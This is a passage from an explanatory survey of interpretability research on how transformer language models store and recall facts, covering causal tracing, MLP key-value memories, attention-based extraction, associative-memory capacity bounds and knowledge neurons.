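Restoring a clean state at "Needle" could help because the state already contains what the rest of the model needs, or because the MLP layers above it convert it into something useful. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues saved the output of every MLP layer at that token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state as before, but fixed the MLP outputs at that token to their saved values, so the restored state could not change them.

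With the MLP layers frozen, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring one in the higher layers still had most of its effect. This suggests that an early state helps only because MLP layers process it further, and that this processing happens in the middle layers and is finished by the upper ones. Freezing the attention layers in the same way produced no such pattern.

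The gap between the normal and frozen runs would narrow anyway as the restored state moves up the network, because fewer MLP layers remain above it to freeze. The more informative results are that the gap closes well before the top and, as the comparison with attention shows, that this happens only when MLP layers are frozen. One weakness of the test is that a frozen layer still writes to the residual stream, and its output is computed from a noised subject. The early states may lose their effect partly because these outputs interfere with the clean information.

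### The localized factual association hypothesis

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, several MLP layers in the middle of the network each receive a vector that encodes the subject and add stored properties of that subject to the residual stream. Their outputs accumulate, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The hypothesis locates a fact by component (MLP layers), depth (certain middle layers) and position (the last token of the subject).

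They weakened the second part with a conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. They cited evidence that researchers can reorder a transformer's layers with little change in its performance. If the conjecture is right, tracing can identify a region where facts tend to be, but which layer holds a particular fact may depend on chance during training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), however, write in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that arbitrarily swapping layers greatly damages a model.

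The hypothesis covers facts that fit the subject-relation-object form. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

### What the averages hide

The figure of 6.6 points is an average over all the facts for one window of layers at one kind of token. When Meng and colleagues instead chose the most effective window of MLP layers for each prompt, wherever it was, the average probability rose to 23.6%, recovering about 15 of the 18.6 points. Picking the highest of many measurements always inflates the result somewhat, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the decisive place varies from fact to fact.

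Meng and colleagues' traces of single prompts show which words the model relied on. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. For the maker of Windows Media Player, it was "Windows". In both cases, the first word of the name is enough to identify the company. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model relied mainly on "Madame", which suggests that it guessed from a French title and may have known nothing about her. In another case, it seems to have used the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that someone played the piano. The sample includes such guesses because Meng and colleagues selected prompts by whether the model answered correctly.

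The layer with the largest effect also varies between facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and found that many had their largest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods had targeted based on average effects. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The study's main analysis used the largest effect at any token in each layer, so some of these peaks may come from tokens outside the subject.

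An average in percentage points also gives more weight to facts to which the model assigns a high probability. GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after the Space Needle prompt, and noise reduced this to 0.1%. Restoring a state can recover up to 92 points for this fact, but at most 5 for a fact that starts at 5%.

The width of the window makes the result even less precise. The strongest MLP window in GPT-2 XL was centred on layer 17 but ran from layer 13 to layer 22. In a 32-layer model, a ten-layer window covers almost a third of the layers. Zhang and Nanda also found that the peak barely stands out with token replacement. The tracing results are therefore much stronger evidence for a broad region of MLP layers than for any particular layer.

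### Why a restored activation does not show storage

Restoring an MLP layer's output can bring back "Seattle" even if an earlier layer retrieved the city in the clean run. Patching overwrites the layer's output, so it does not test what the layer's own weights contributed.

A second problem is that the noise removes the subject's whole identity, not just its city. The restored vector might only identify the subject as the Space Needle, and components elsewhere might then supply "Seattle". Restoring the subject's clean embeddings also brings the answer back, but this does not mean that the embedding table stores the locations of landmarks. The severed-graph test only partly addresses this problem, because it froze the MLP layers at only one token, and those at the end of the prompt could still have derived the city from the subject's identity.

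Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing shows where a model's activations carry factual information during a run.

### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-J and on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. Both models had the same two sites, but attention in the first layers was more important at the subject's last token than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggested that the attention weights might store some of the facts, or that a model with fewer layers might have to gather the words of the subject's name within a layer or two.

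*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early site depended mainly on early MLP layers. In Alibaba's Qwen models, early attention also had large effects, which were larger than those of the MLP layers in the smaller models examined most closely. The same was true of models that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen models on outputs from its own R1. A DeepSeek model built on LLaMA behaved like LLaMA, so the pattern seems to come from the base model. The number of layers does not explain it. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, with 12 and 24 layers, showed no clear early attention effect, while GPT-2 Large, with 36, did.

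Meng and colleagues then ran a severing test on the layers where the effects were most concentrated. They restored a clean state while holding either the attention or the MLP output of those layers at its corrupted value, and measured how much the indirect effect fell.

| Model | Effect lost when attention is severed | Effect lost when MLP is severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
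| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Severing the MLP layers removed most of the effect in all four models. Severing attention removed the least in the two Qwen-based models, where attention had seemed to matter most in the first experiment. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the test, arguing that information can get around a severed attention layer by other routes. They therefore tried a stronger intervention, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions at that token were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing early attention substantially reduced this number in the two Qwen-based models, and Choe and colleagues conclude that such models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

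Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that these models need early attention to recall facts. Without attention, no information about the word "Space" reaches the position of "Needle", so the model could not identify the tower, no matter where its facts were stored. Zeroing early layers can also damage much more than factual recall. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task. The results also did not consistently follow model family. This test pointed to early attention in LLaMA-3.2-3B and gave inconsistent results in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

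Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the early MLP site in both LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen, early attention also made a smaller contribution, which their evidence suggests adds to the role of the MLP layers rather than replacing it.

They also traced two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. In these models every token can attend to every other token, including later ones, so the subject's whole name is available even to tokens before its last one. Both models still had an early MLP site at the subject's last token. Dream may have inherited this site, because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, but LLaDA's developers trained their model from scratch. One-way attention therefore cannot be the only reason for the site's position.

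The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out. To check whether this was only because the models were less sure of their answers, Park and Jo expressed each effect as a share of that fact's total effect and compared facts to which the paired models gave similar probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still only 18–57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's. Within each model, the peak was higher for facts the model was more confident about, but it stayed in the same place. This suggests that Meng and colleagues did not find the early site just because their averages weighted facts unevenly.

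The depth of the site differs between models. *Moir* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, used causal tracing to choose which MLP layers to edit. It chose layers 3–8 in Llama-3.1-8B, 9–14 in OLMo-2-7B and 12–17 in Qwen3-8B. Llama has 32 layers, so its chosen layers are all in the first third of the network. The claim about middle layers has therefore transferred least well of the hypothesis's three parts.

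### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs. Restoring this combined output doesn't show whether one expert was responsible.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, applied causal tracing to two mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, while Mixtral-8x7B has eight per layer and uses two. They added noise to the subject, restored the output of one block at the last token of the prompt, and measured the change in the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. They used 128 facts to choose the most effective layer and the expert to test within it, then measured the effects of that layer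 and expert on 128 other facts.

In Qwen3, restoring the block at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. Restoring the contribution of a single expert, number 69, raised it by 0.46. This was 0.40 more than restoring other experts active in the same layer. Inserting the expert's contribution from a different fact did not help, so the effect depended on the fact. But restoring this expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

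Mixtral gave a different result. Restoring the block at layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the selected expert raised it by only 0.10, less than the other active expert did. Together, the two experts chosen by the router raised it by 0.30 more on average than other pairs from the same layer, so the useful contribution came from the pair. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in too many respects for the comparison to show why one has a specialized expert and the other does not. They also intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so their study does not test whether these models have an early site at the subject.

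Other evidence on how widely mixture-of-experts models spread their knowledge is also mixed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, disabled the ten most important attention heads in a mixture-of-experts model and in an ordinary one. A score based on whether the right answer was among the top ten predictions fell by less than 10% in the mixture-of-experts model and by more than 50% in the ordinary one. They infer that the mixture-of-experts model spreads its knowledge more widely. But disabling heads tests how facts are retrieved and moved, so the result is weak evidence of how many experts store them. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites growing evidence that experts specialize by function or meaning, including work in which researchers reliably changed a model's behaviour by switching off individual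 experts.

### A case from pharmacology

Most of these studies used short statements about well-known people, places and companies. Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, instead studied what models know about groups of drugs. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a Llama model further trained on biomedical text, two-option questions, such as whether ergotamine or araldite is a vasoconstrictor agent. The models chose correctly 90% and 92% of the time. In the corrupted run, they named another drug group, such as bronchoconstrictor agents, which made the other option correct. They then restored clean activations and measured what share of the logit difference this recovered.

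Within the name of the drug group, the strongest effects came from roughly the first ten layers and from tokens in the middle of the name, while its last token had much less effect. This was true for the residual stream and for windows of ten MLP layers. The largest effect of the MLP layers averaged 0.76 within the name and 0.80 at the last token of the prompt. Khwaja and colleagues contrast this with the early site that Meng and colleagues found, and suggest that models may form representations of drug groups through a different circuit.

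The choice of prompts could also explain the difference. "Vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" differ only before their shared last word. Restoring the differing tokens in an early layer nearly turns one prompt back into the other, but restoring the last token changes little until attention has brought it information from the rest of the name. Meng and colleagues added noise to every subject token, so their experiment did not have this asymmetry.

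The prompts also limit which knowledge the experiment can find. Answering requires knowledge of what ergotamine does. If Meng and colleagues' hypothesis is right, the model would recall this at the "ergotamine" tokens. Those tokens are the same in both prompts, so patching would miss components that recall the drug's properties in the same way in both runs.

Khwaja and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell opposing drug groups apart, such as adrenergic alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists. Probes on single tokens performed near chance, while probes on the sum of all the tokens in the name were almost perfect. They take this as evidence that the model distributes the meaning of a drug group across several tokens. But the summed probes worked equally well on the embeddings, before the first layer had processed them. At that stage a probe can separate the two groups because their names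 contain different tokens, which requires no knowledge of pharmacology.

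## How does a fact travel from the subject of a sentence to the answer?

Causal tracing pointed to MLP layers at the last token of the subject and to attention at the end of the prompt, but it did not show what happens between them. Later studies have worked out much of the route for facts that a model recalls in a single step, such as the city of the Space Needle. (A later section covers questions that require two facts in a row.)

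### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron in an MLP layer works like an entry in a memory: its key, in the layer's first weight matrix, matches some pattern in the text so far, and its value, in the second, is what the neuron writes in response. With the biases included, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the formula is

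MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢ + c

where bᵢ and c are the biases and f is the nonlinear function.

A toy residual stream has four coordinates, which stand for "the previous word is Space", "the current word is Needle", "Seattle" and "sewing". Let f(z) = max(0, z). Neuron A has the key (1, 1, 0, 0), a bias of −1 and the value (0, 0, 2, 0). Neuron B has the key (0, 1, 0, 0), no bias and the value (0, 0, 0, 0.5).

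| Text | x | Neuron A | Neuron B | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1, 0, 0) | max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0.5) |
| Knitting Needle | (0, 1, 0, 0) | max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) |

Neuron A is an AND gate because it writes "Seattle" only when both words are present. Neuron B responds to any needle. In a real model, the coordinates are not labeled, and thousands of neurons write to the same stream.

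Geva and colleagues studied what real keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 65–80% of the passages fitted a pattern. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as ending with the word "substitutes". Higher layers had more neurons that responded to a topic, such as television shows. The students saw only the passages that activated each neuron most, so the neurons may also respond more weakly to other things.

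The evidence on values is weaker. The researchers multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token, then checked whether the highest-scoring token matched the next word in the passage that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but from layer 11 upwards the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some neurons therefore map a pattern directly to the next word, but by this test they are a small minority.

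A layer also usually blends hundreds of entries instead of retrieving one, although the computation has the form of a memory. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's summed output differed from the top token of every neuron in the layer.

### Following the information

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J get from a subject and a relation to an answer. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

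1. Early MLP layers enrich the representation at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers bring the requested attribute from the subject to the last token.

The researchers' main tool was attention knockout. An attention head exponentiates and normalizes the scores for pairs of positions to get weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the later position receives nothing directly from the earlier one. Because information can still pass through other layers when only one is blocked, the researchers blocked windows of nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

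Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject. In a further test on GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived when only the subject's last token was left unblocked. When a different subject token was the only one left, the prediction typically lost 50–100% of its probability.

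Part of the measured effect is unrelated to facts, because GPT-like models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. With attention to that token left intact, blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by at most 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5–20 of GPT-J, blocking the other words lowered it by less than 5% instead of about 20%. The two peaks remained in the same order.

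To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues multiplied the state at the subject's last token by the output matrix, as if the model were about to predict a word there, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The attributes rate is the share of these 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after common words are removed. At the subject's last token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. Choe and colleagues later used the same measure in their tests of Qwen models.

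The researchers then set the output of ten consecutive layers at this token to zero. Removing early MLP layers from GPT-2 XL reduced the attributes rate by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that the MLP layers build the representation, but the measure captures association more than fact, because a word can appear in an article about someone without being true of that person. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

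For the last step, the researchers examined what attention wrote to the final position. They counted an extraction event whenever the top-scoring token of a layer's attention output was the model's eventual answer. Attention had at least one such event for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. By the same test, the MLP layers at that position produced the answer for 31.3% and 41% of prompts, respectively. When the researchers blocked attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL, the share of prompts with an attention extraction event fell to 30.2%. The account therefore describes most predictions but leaves a sizeable share unexplained.

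Attention heads rely on the MLP layers to enrich the subject's representation, but some heads also contain associations in their own weights. Extraction fell by up to half when the researchers gave the attention layers an earlier, less enriched version of the subject. However, before an extraction event, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's representation promoted, and the head then moved it to first place. To test whether the heads contained the associations themselves, the researchers applied each head's linear transformation to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. In 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, at least one head in the layer had the right answer among its top ten outputs for one of those tokens. A few heads encoded hundreds of such pairs, including "Korea" with "Seoul" and "Helsinki" with "Finnish".

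The test is approximate because heads in the upper layers read enriched states rather than raw embeddings. Even so, its results complicate Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that MLP layers store the fact and attention only carries it.

### Recall as a sum of weak contributions

In the three-step account, the relation acts like a query that selects one attribute from the enriched subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that much of this selection happens by addition. They studied Pythia-2.8B on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used direct logit attribution to measure how much each component's output adds to each token's logit. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions, they could also measure separately what each head drew from the subject and from the relation.

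They found four sources of the answer, all acting at the last token. Subject heads read mostly from the subject and promote its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads read mostly from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

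A made-up example with three candidate answers shows how such contributions combine. The first three columns of numbers are logits:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 47% |
| Relation head alone | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 45% |
| Both | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 74% |

Neither head's output ranks Italy above every alternative, but the sum of their outputs does. Chughtai and colleagues use the word "additive" only for cases like this, where components each raise the right answer and their contributions to it add up, and where their output patterns differ, which excludes two copies of the same head.

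Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. For example, after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that relation heads carry little information about the subject. Preliminary results indicate that the separation between subject and relation heads is weaker in larger models. The dataset was small and written by hand, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Direct logit attribution also leaves out any effect a head has through later components.

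If recall is additive, there may be no single component that holds the fact, and which components researchers find depends on which answers they compare. In the example, the relation head raises the logits of "Italy" and "Spain" equally, so it adds nothing to the difference between them. Researchers using that metric would find only the subject head. If they compared "Italy" with "Rome" instead, the relation head would contribute all of the difference and the subject head none. Chughtai and colleagues criticize the work on indirect object identification for this reason. It measured the difference between "Mary" and "John", which explained how GPT-2 picks the right name but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

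Ablation can mislead in a similar way. Removing the relation head lowers the probability of "Italy" from 74% to 47%, although the head contains no information about the Colosseum. An ablation test would therefore count the head as necessary for this fact, and for the location of every other landmark in Italy or Spain. To find components that hold the fact itself, researchers need to change the subject while keeping the relation fixed. Even then, several heads and MLP layers may each supply part of the answer.

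Chughtai and colleagues also suggest that their results help explain the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". The heads and MLP layers that map A to B work in only one direction, so strengthening them does not strengthen the path from B to A. They call this evidence indirect.

### Where reverse-engineering got stuck

None of these studies explains how the early MLP layers perform the lookup. *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tried to work this out for one narrow kind of fact, whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team used 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia-2.8B gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. A name such as "Michael Jordan" was useful because neither word alone determines the sport.

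The first part of the project went well. Numbering layers from 0, the team reduced the model to three stages:

- **Concatenation.** The attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the position of the surname.
- **Lookup.** The MLP layers 2–6 turn the combined names into a representation from which a linear function can read the sport.
- **Extraction.** Attention heads, chiefly head 20 in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

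When the team replaced the extraction stage with a linear classifier built from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also disabled the attention heads after layer 1 and cut off the lookup after layer 6, accuracy was still about 85%. Feeding the model the name alone made little difference, so the lookup does not depend on the prompt being about sport. These results agree with the enrichment step and locate it precisely, at least for these athletes.

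The remaining task was to explain five MLP layers, and here the researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that they had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal". They tested two hypotheses. The simpler one was that many neurons each act as an AND gate, like neuron A in the earlier example, and that each one writes everything the model knows about the athlete. Three results contradicted it:

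- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers harmed performance, so the layers do not work independently.
- Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
- The neurons that passed the sport on to the extraction heads mostly did not compute the AND themselves.

To get the last of these results, the team compared a neuron's response to "Michael Jordan" with its responses to names that shared one of those words or neither, using the same four-way difference as Kadu and colleagues' test for interactions. If a neuron computes the AND, the interaction should arise in its own activation function. In the median neuron, only about 23% of the interaction arose there, and the rest was already in the input. The team cautions that this experiment involved many subjective choices.

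The other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", starts from a limit on linear functions. If f is linear in the two names, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

A neuron that responds to both real basketball players must then also respond to at least one of the invented ones. The first MLP layers might solve this by scrambling each full name into a nearly unique vector, a "hash", which later layers could match to a sport. Probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, but a pure hash contains no information about sport, so probes on the early layers should have performed at chance and then improved suddenly. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which a pure hash would not do. Because these layers did break up much of the linear structure, the researchers think the hashing hypothesis may be partly true,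 but they found this very hard to test.

One neuron in layer 5 responded more to baseball players than to others. Replacing its activation with the mean raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron was only one part of a widely distributed computation, and on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External links".

This failure may be due more to the task than to the methods. An algorithm, such as one for copying a repeated sequence, has intermediate steps that researchers can look for. But there is almost no rule for getting from a name to a sport, so a network can store the pairs in any arrangement that gives the right outputs, and training does little to favor one that people can read.

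### How a weight matrix stores associations

Theoretical work shows how a network could store many facts without giving any of them a place of its own. In the simplest model, each subject x has a random vector eₓ of length 1 with d entries, and each answer y has a random vector u_y of the same kind. One matrix can store a whole list of facts f:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

Each fact adds one term to the matrix W, the product of its answer's vector and its subject's vector. To recall a fact, the model multiplies W by the subject's vector and picks the answer whose vector best matches the result.

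Multiplying the Space Needle's vector by W gives the vector for "Seattle" plus a small multiple of every other stored answer's vector, because the subjects' vectors overlap slightly. The dot product of two random vectors is typically around 1/√d in size. The score of "Seattle" is therefore about 1, while a wrong answer collects interference from N facts, each contributing about 1/d with a random sign, for a total of roughly (√N)/d. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 facts, this is 0.1, small enough for the right answer to win. Exactly perpendicular vectors would not interfere, but 1,000 dimensions have room for only 1,000 of them, so the matrix could store only 1,000 facts.

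Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that such a matrix can store a number of facts, N, nearly proportional to its number of weights, d². The proof assumes that no two subjects share an answer. If some do, the capacity may drop to about d. The proof also requires d² to be much larger than N(log N)⁴, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026). In experiments, d² had to grow only in proportion to N log N for trained matrices to store N facts. Nichani and colleagues also proved that an MLP layer with m neurons has a capacity nearly proportional to md.

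In this model, each fact has its own term in the sum, but that term changes every entry of the matrix, so no single weight holds the fact. Rank-one edits, which a later section covers, work by adding another such term. Real MLP layers are more complicated, but the model makes it less surprising that *Fact Finding* located a lookup in five layers without finding separate parts for separate athletes.

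Nichani and colleagues also studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, which had to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. They proved that it can reach 100% accuracy if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights, with the number needed growing roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Either layer can therefore store the facts. This is consistent with the associations that Geva and colleagues found in the weights of attention heads, but the theorems show only that suitable weights exist and do not predict what training produces in a large model. When Nichani and colleagues analysed training in a simplified version, the model first learned to give answers typical of the relation, whatever the subject, much as relation heads do.

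### How many facts fit?

A counting argument sets a limit for any design. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If each of K subjects can have any of V answers, there are V^K possible lists of facts, and a design that can store every list needs a different setting for each. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) derives from this that

bW ≥ K log₂ V

If each fact has 1,024 possible answers, storing one million facts takes 10 million bits, which requires at least 625,000 16-bit parameters. Some mathematical constructions store N facts with only about √N parameters, but Nichani and colleagues note that each parameter then needs about √N bits of precision, so the total number of bits is no smaller.

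Trained models fall well short of 16 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained several kinds of transformers on invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits using random sequences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge, combines these results into a range of 2–4 bits. A fact with 1,024 equally likely answers takes up five parameters at 2 bits per parameter and just under three at 3.6. The same paper cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data.

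In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that such estimates are too pessimistic because earlier studies trained for too short a time and tuned their models too little. They trained one-layer transformers on random subject-relation-object triples, showed them each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the smallest width at which a model learned every fact. Across 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, this width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width. Adding layers helped less. With width fixed at 8, capacity grew more slowly than the number of layers.

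In this result, the attention and MLP weights grow only as (log N)², which is slower than the counting limit requires. The embedding table, which Basareh and colleagues count separately, probably makes up the difference. They trained it with the rest of the model, and it has a row for every entity, so it grows with the dataset. If the number of rows is proportional to N, the table has about N log N entries, which is the growth the limit requires. For large datasets, much of the information must therefore be in the embeddings.

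Ordinary language models are less able to do this because their vocabularies are fixed, and names such as "Space Needle" consist of several tokens that also occur in other names. The embedding of "Needle" can store what is true of needles in general, but the model has to combine it with "Space" in a later layer to answer "Seattle".

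## Do single neurons or features hold single facts?

If an MLP layer works like a key-value memory, a single fact might occupy only a few of its entries. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such entries in BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They called what they found knowledge neurons. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses their method to find neurons for knowledge about social bias.

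### Knowledge neurons

Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let P(w) be the probability of "Dublin" when researchers set one neuron's activation to w and let the rest of the model run as usual. If the neuron's normal activation is w̄, its score is

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

This technique, called integrated gradients, raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation and adds up the changes in probability along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. Because the formula varies only one neuron, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if researchers set the neuron to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 40% with the neuron at its normal activation and 34% with it at zero, the score is 0.06.

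A neuron with a high score may have nothing to do with Ireland, since it might respond to the sentence's grammar or to the word "capital". To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used ParaRel, a dataset with an average of nearly nine wordings for each relation. For each wording of a fact, they kept the neurons whose scores were more than a fifth of the highest. They then discarded neurons that didn't recur in enough of the wordings, starting with a cut-off of 70%.

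This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The small overlap between the sets is more informative. Two facts shared an average of 1.23 neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen by how active they were, both interventions changed the probability by less than 2%. These changes are relative, so a 29% reduction lowers a probability of 50% to about 35%, and the right answer may still be the most likely one. The zeroing test also nearly repeats the selection, because the score used to choose neurons already measures the effect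 of zeroing a neuron.

Tests on sentences from the web provide more independent evidence. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the object, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject. But the researchers blanked out the object in the first group and a random word in the second, so a neuron that only promotes "Dublin" whenever the model is about to predict it would produce the same difference. However, the neurons for Ireland's capital responded much less to a sentence praising Dublin as a destination in Ireland than to one describing it as the capital, so they also seem sensitive to the relation.

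Dai and colleagues examined neurons only at the blank, where BERT makes its prediction, and most of the neurons they selected were in the top layers. Meng and colleagues instead located recall at the subject. Knowledge neurons may therefore act after recall, by turning the retrieved information into a word.

### Grammar, paraphrases and routing

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which BERT has to choose a determiner that agrees with the noun. The procedure found one neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". It selected the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Like the neurons found for facts, these neurons were in the top layers.

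Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used these words. "Scattered" became less likely too. It can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often describes a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns" based on which words tend to occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. They add that suppressing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice between singular and plural, reversing it in at most 5.2% of cases.

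The grammar result shows that the procedure can return a handful of neurons for a regularity that involves no facts about the world. Finding a handful of neurons for Ireland's capital is therefore weak evidence that those neurons store that fact. The result does not rule out neurons that store facts, since a model needs both grammar and facts.

The filter also assumes that a fact has the same neurons however someone asks about it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption in three models by computing a consistency score for each fact:

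consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

The researchers classed facts with low scores as inconsistent. Under all three methods of finding neurons, the same 42% of facts in GPT-2 and 77% in LLaMA3-8B were inconsistent. These percentages depend on the researchers' threshold. But even the facts classed as consistent in LLaMA3-8B scored below 0.2 on average, so more than four-fifths of their neurons appeared for only one wording.

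Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording but only 0.04 on paraphrases. Zeroing the neurons found for any of the wordings raised the score on paraphrases to 0.40 but also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text. They propose that these neurons belong to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones become active.

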